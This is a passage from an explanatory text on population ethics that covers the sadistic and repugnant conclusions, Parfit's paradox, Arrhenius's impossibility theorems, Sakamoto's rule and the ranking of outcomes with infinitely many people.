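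The average view also implies that adding a bad life can be better than adding good ones. In Sakamoto's example, ten people start with 10 units of utility each. Adding a hundred people with 1 unit each lowers the average to 1.8, while adding one person at −1, whose life is worse than nothing, lowers it only to 9. Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion. The average view also implies that it is better for a million people to be in agony at −99 each than for one person to be at −100.

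Another proposal is to count a life as an improvement only if it is above some critical level. If the level is 1, we subtract 1 from each person's number and then add, as in the last row of the table. The thousand now score much higher. But a life between 0 and 1 makes the outcome worse, even though it is worth living. Adding one person at −10 changes the score by −11, and adding twenty people at 0.2 changes it by −16. On this view, we should prefer adding the person who suffers, which is the sadistic conclusion again.

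It is also hard to choose the critical level. If it is 1, a million people at 1.1 score 100,000 and beat the thousand people at 100. If it is 20, lives just above the level are much better, but adding a life at 15 counts as making things worse. If lives between 0 and the critical level counted as zero, adding the twenty people would be harmless, but so would lowering somebody from 0.9 to 0.1, contrary to the Pareto principle.

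We could also let each extra good life add less than the one before, so their combined value approaches a limit. A small population with excellent lives can then be better than any number of people with a utility of 0.2. But few of us think extra lives of suffering matter less and less. Suppose a million very happy people and one miserable person make a good population. If we keep multiplying both numbers by the same factor, the value of the happy lives levels off while the badness of the miserable ones keeps growing, so the population eventually becomes bad even though the proportions have not changed.

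### Parfit's paradox

We can reach the repugnant conclusion without assuming the total view, through steps like those that led from one great harm to many tiny ones.

1. Start with 1,000 people at 100.
2. Add 1,000 people at 50, without affecting anybody else. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since nobody loses and the new lives are good.
3. Give all 2,000 people 80. The same people exist as in step 2, and the total, the average and equality all improve.

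If we can always compare two populations, 2,000 people with a utility of 80 each are better than 1,000 people with 100 each. If we repeat this step until we have taken it 28 times, doubling the population and cutting each person's utility by a fifth each time, we reach about 268 billion people with 0.19 each.

On the average view, step 2 makes things worse because the average falls from 100 to 75. An egalitarian may object to the inequality it creates. The step is harder to reject if it also raises the original thousand people to 101. The step then benefits everyone who would exist anyway and adds only lives well worth living, but the average still falls.

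### Impossibility results

Arrhenius (2000) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* that any ranking based on well-being that meets three reasonable conditions leads to at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. Many concluded that no acceptable rule could avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions.

Sakamoto found a rule that avoids both and still respects anonymity and the Pareto principle. It adds two numbers. The first rises with total well-being but never goes above a limit, which we can set at 1. The second is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of all *n* people's levels, or 0 if anybody is at 0 or below. The thousand people at 100 score about 101, and the million at 0.2 score about 1.2.

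The rule has a strange consequence. If one person at 0 joins the thousand, their score falls from 101 to about 1, and the million at 0.2 are now better. No gain to the thousand, however large, could make up for the newcomer. Sakamoto proves that if we require such gains to be possible, the repugnant conclusion returns:

1. Take any population with good lives. Add one person at 0 and raise the others enough to make up for it.
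2. Add as many more people at 0 as we like. To avoid the sadistic conclusion, adding one person just above 0 must be at least as good as adding a million just below it, and adding a million just above 0 must be at least as good as adding one just below. If tiny changes never cause sudden jumps in the ranking, adding one person at 0 is then exactly as good as adding a million, so the extra people make no difference.
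3. Share the well-being equally. This is no worse, since the total stays the same.

Everyone now has a tiny positive amount, and the outcome is at least as good as the one we started with.

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, so Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, looked for a theorem that doesn't assume we must avoid it. The "very repugnant conclusion" is harder to accept. On the total view, a thousand people at 100, who add up to 100,000, are worse than a thousand people in torment at −100 plus two million at 0.2, who add up to 300,000. Arrhenius proved that no ranking meets all of the following five conditions, simplified here, the last of which rules out the very repugnant conclusion.

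| Condition | A view that violates it |
|---|---|
| If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, it is better | Hardly any |
| Giving enough people excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living is at least as good as slightly benefiting one other person | Leximin |
| Lowering one person slightly is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to the same level | Ranking by the best-off person |
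| For some number of bad lives, adding them is never better than adding good lives, however many | The average view and critical levels |
| For some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones, adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones and any number of lives barely worth living | The total view |

### Which condition to give up

The philosopher Knutsson rejects an assumption that most of Arrhenius's theorems share, that making well-off people even better off can outweigh somebody else's suffering. Knutsson thinks it would be wrong to favour such trades, so a good theory need not allow them. This is easy to accept if the suffering is torture, but the assumption concerns a slight worsening for one person. Anyone who rejects it must sometimes prevent one person's pain from getting slightly worse rather than give excellent lives to any number of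 other people.

Others think that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. On this view, we should ignore the well-being of people who exist in only one of the two outcomes. If the thousand people at 100 would also be among the million at 0.2, they would be worse off in the larger population, so the smaller one is better. But if the two populations have no members in common, they are equally good or impossible to compare. The view also implies that the woman who is ill has no reason to wait for the sake of her child.

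In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues say they think the field has paid too much attention to avoiding the repugnant conclusion. The 29 authors, including Broome, Greaves, Ng and Pivato, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They also see no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent just because the conclusion follows from many plausible principles. They take no position on whether the conclusion is true or whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour.

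Their reasons for agreeing differ. Some distrust our intuitions because we can't grasp very large numbers or because we picture ourselves among the happy few. We may also imagine lives "barely worth living" as not worth living at all. Our difficulty with large numbers can't be the whole explanation, since many people also dislike Sakamoto's choice of 101 people at 1 over ten people at 10.

Something like the repugnant conclusion follows even from the average view. Suppose ten million people exist, each with utility 0, and we can add either a thousand people at 100 or a million at 0.2. Adding the thousand raises the average to 0.010, and adding the million raises it to 0.018. So anyone who rejects the total view because it favours adding the million has the same reason to reject the average view.

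Late in life, Parfit called his earlier reasoning a mistake, because we can't reject strong arguments just by pointing out that their conclusions are implausible. Zuber and his co-authors do not claim that he would have agreed with them.

### Infinitely many people

If humanity never dies out, there will be infinitely many people, and totals stop being useful. The total is infinite whether everyone has a utility of 2 or everyone has a utility of 1. The average can depend on the order in which we list people. If infinitely many people are at 1 and infinitely many are at 0, the average settles at ½ when we alternate between them, but at ⅔ when we list two people at 1 before each person at 0.

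Anonymity and the Pareto principle, which fit together easily when the number of people is finite, now conflict. Compare two outcomes for an endless list of people:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Outcome Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

Person 2 is better off in Y and everybody else is equally well off in both outcomes, so by the Pareto principle Y is better. But both outcomes contain infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at 0, so we can pair the people in X one-to-one with people at the same level in Y, leaving nobody out. The outcomes therefore differ only in who has which level, and by anonymity they are equally good.

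The usual response is to weaken anonymity so that it covers only rearrangements of a finite number of people's levels. This removes the contradiction, because no such rearrangement turns X into Y. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, review what is then possible. In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that some complete ranking satisfies the weaker anonymity and the full Pareto principle. But in 2010 Luc Lauwers showed that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly. We also can't represent one by giving each outcome a numerical score, even if each person has only two possible levels of well-being.

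Economists have therefore also weakened the Pareto principle. Dubey and Laguzzi count an outcome as better if nobody loses and all but a finite number of people gain. In October 2026 they proved that scores satisfying this condition and the weaker anonymity condition exist exactly when the possible levels of well-being include no set ordered like the integers, which go on forever in both directions. The levels 1, 2, 3, … include no such set because any set of them has a lowest member. The levels between 0 and 1 do include one, such as …, ¼, ⅓, ½, ⅔, ¾, …. In that case, a ranking that meets both conditions may still exist, but nobody can describe it explicitly.

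Here is where the line lies for different versions of the Pareto principle:

| Who must gain, if nobody loses, for the outcome to be better | When numerical scores exist |
|---|---|
| At least one person | Never, if there are two or more possible levels |
| All but a vanishing share of people (for example, everyone except persons 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on) | Only if the number of possible levels is finite |
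| All but a finite number of people | Only if no set of levels is ordered like the integers |
| Everyone | Only if no set of levels is ordered like the integers |

Dubey and Laguzzi construct scores that are not sums. If the levels are 1, 2, 3, …, the outcome with fewer people at the lowest level is better, and if those counts are equal, we compare the next level up. Everyone having 2 is therefore better than one person having 1 and everyone else a million, as under leximin. If the levels have a highest member but no lowest, we start at the top, and the outcome with more people there is better. So whether the rule favours the worst off or the best off depends on the shape of the scale, not on any judgement about whose gains matter more.

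If there are infinitely many people, a utilitarian can still compare some outcomes by adding up differences instead of totals. If a choice affects only a finite number of people, we add up their gains and losses and ignore everyone else. If the net gain from choosing Y over X is 1, then Y is better by 1. This method requires giving up the stronger form of anonymity, because we have to keep track of which person has which level of utility. It also fails if infinitely many people gain 1 and infinitely many others lose 1, because 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … does not settle on any total.
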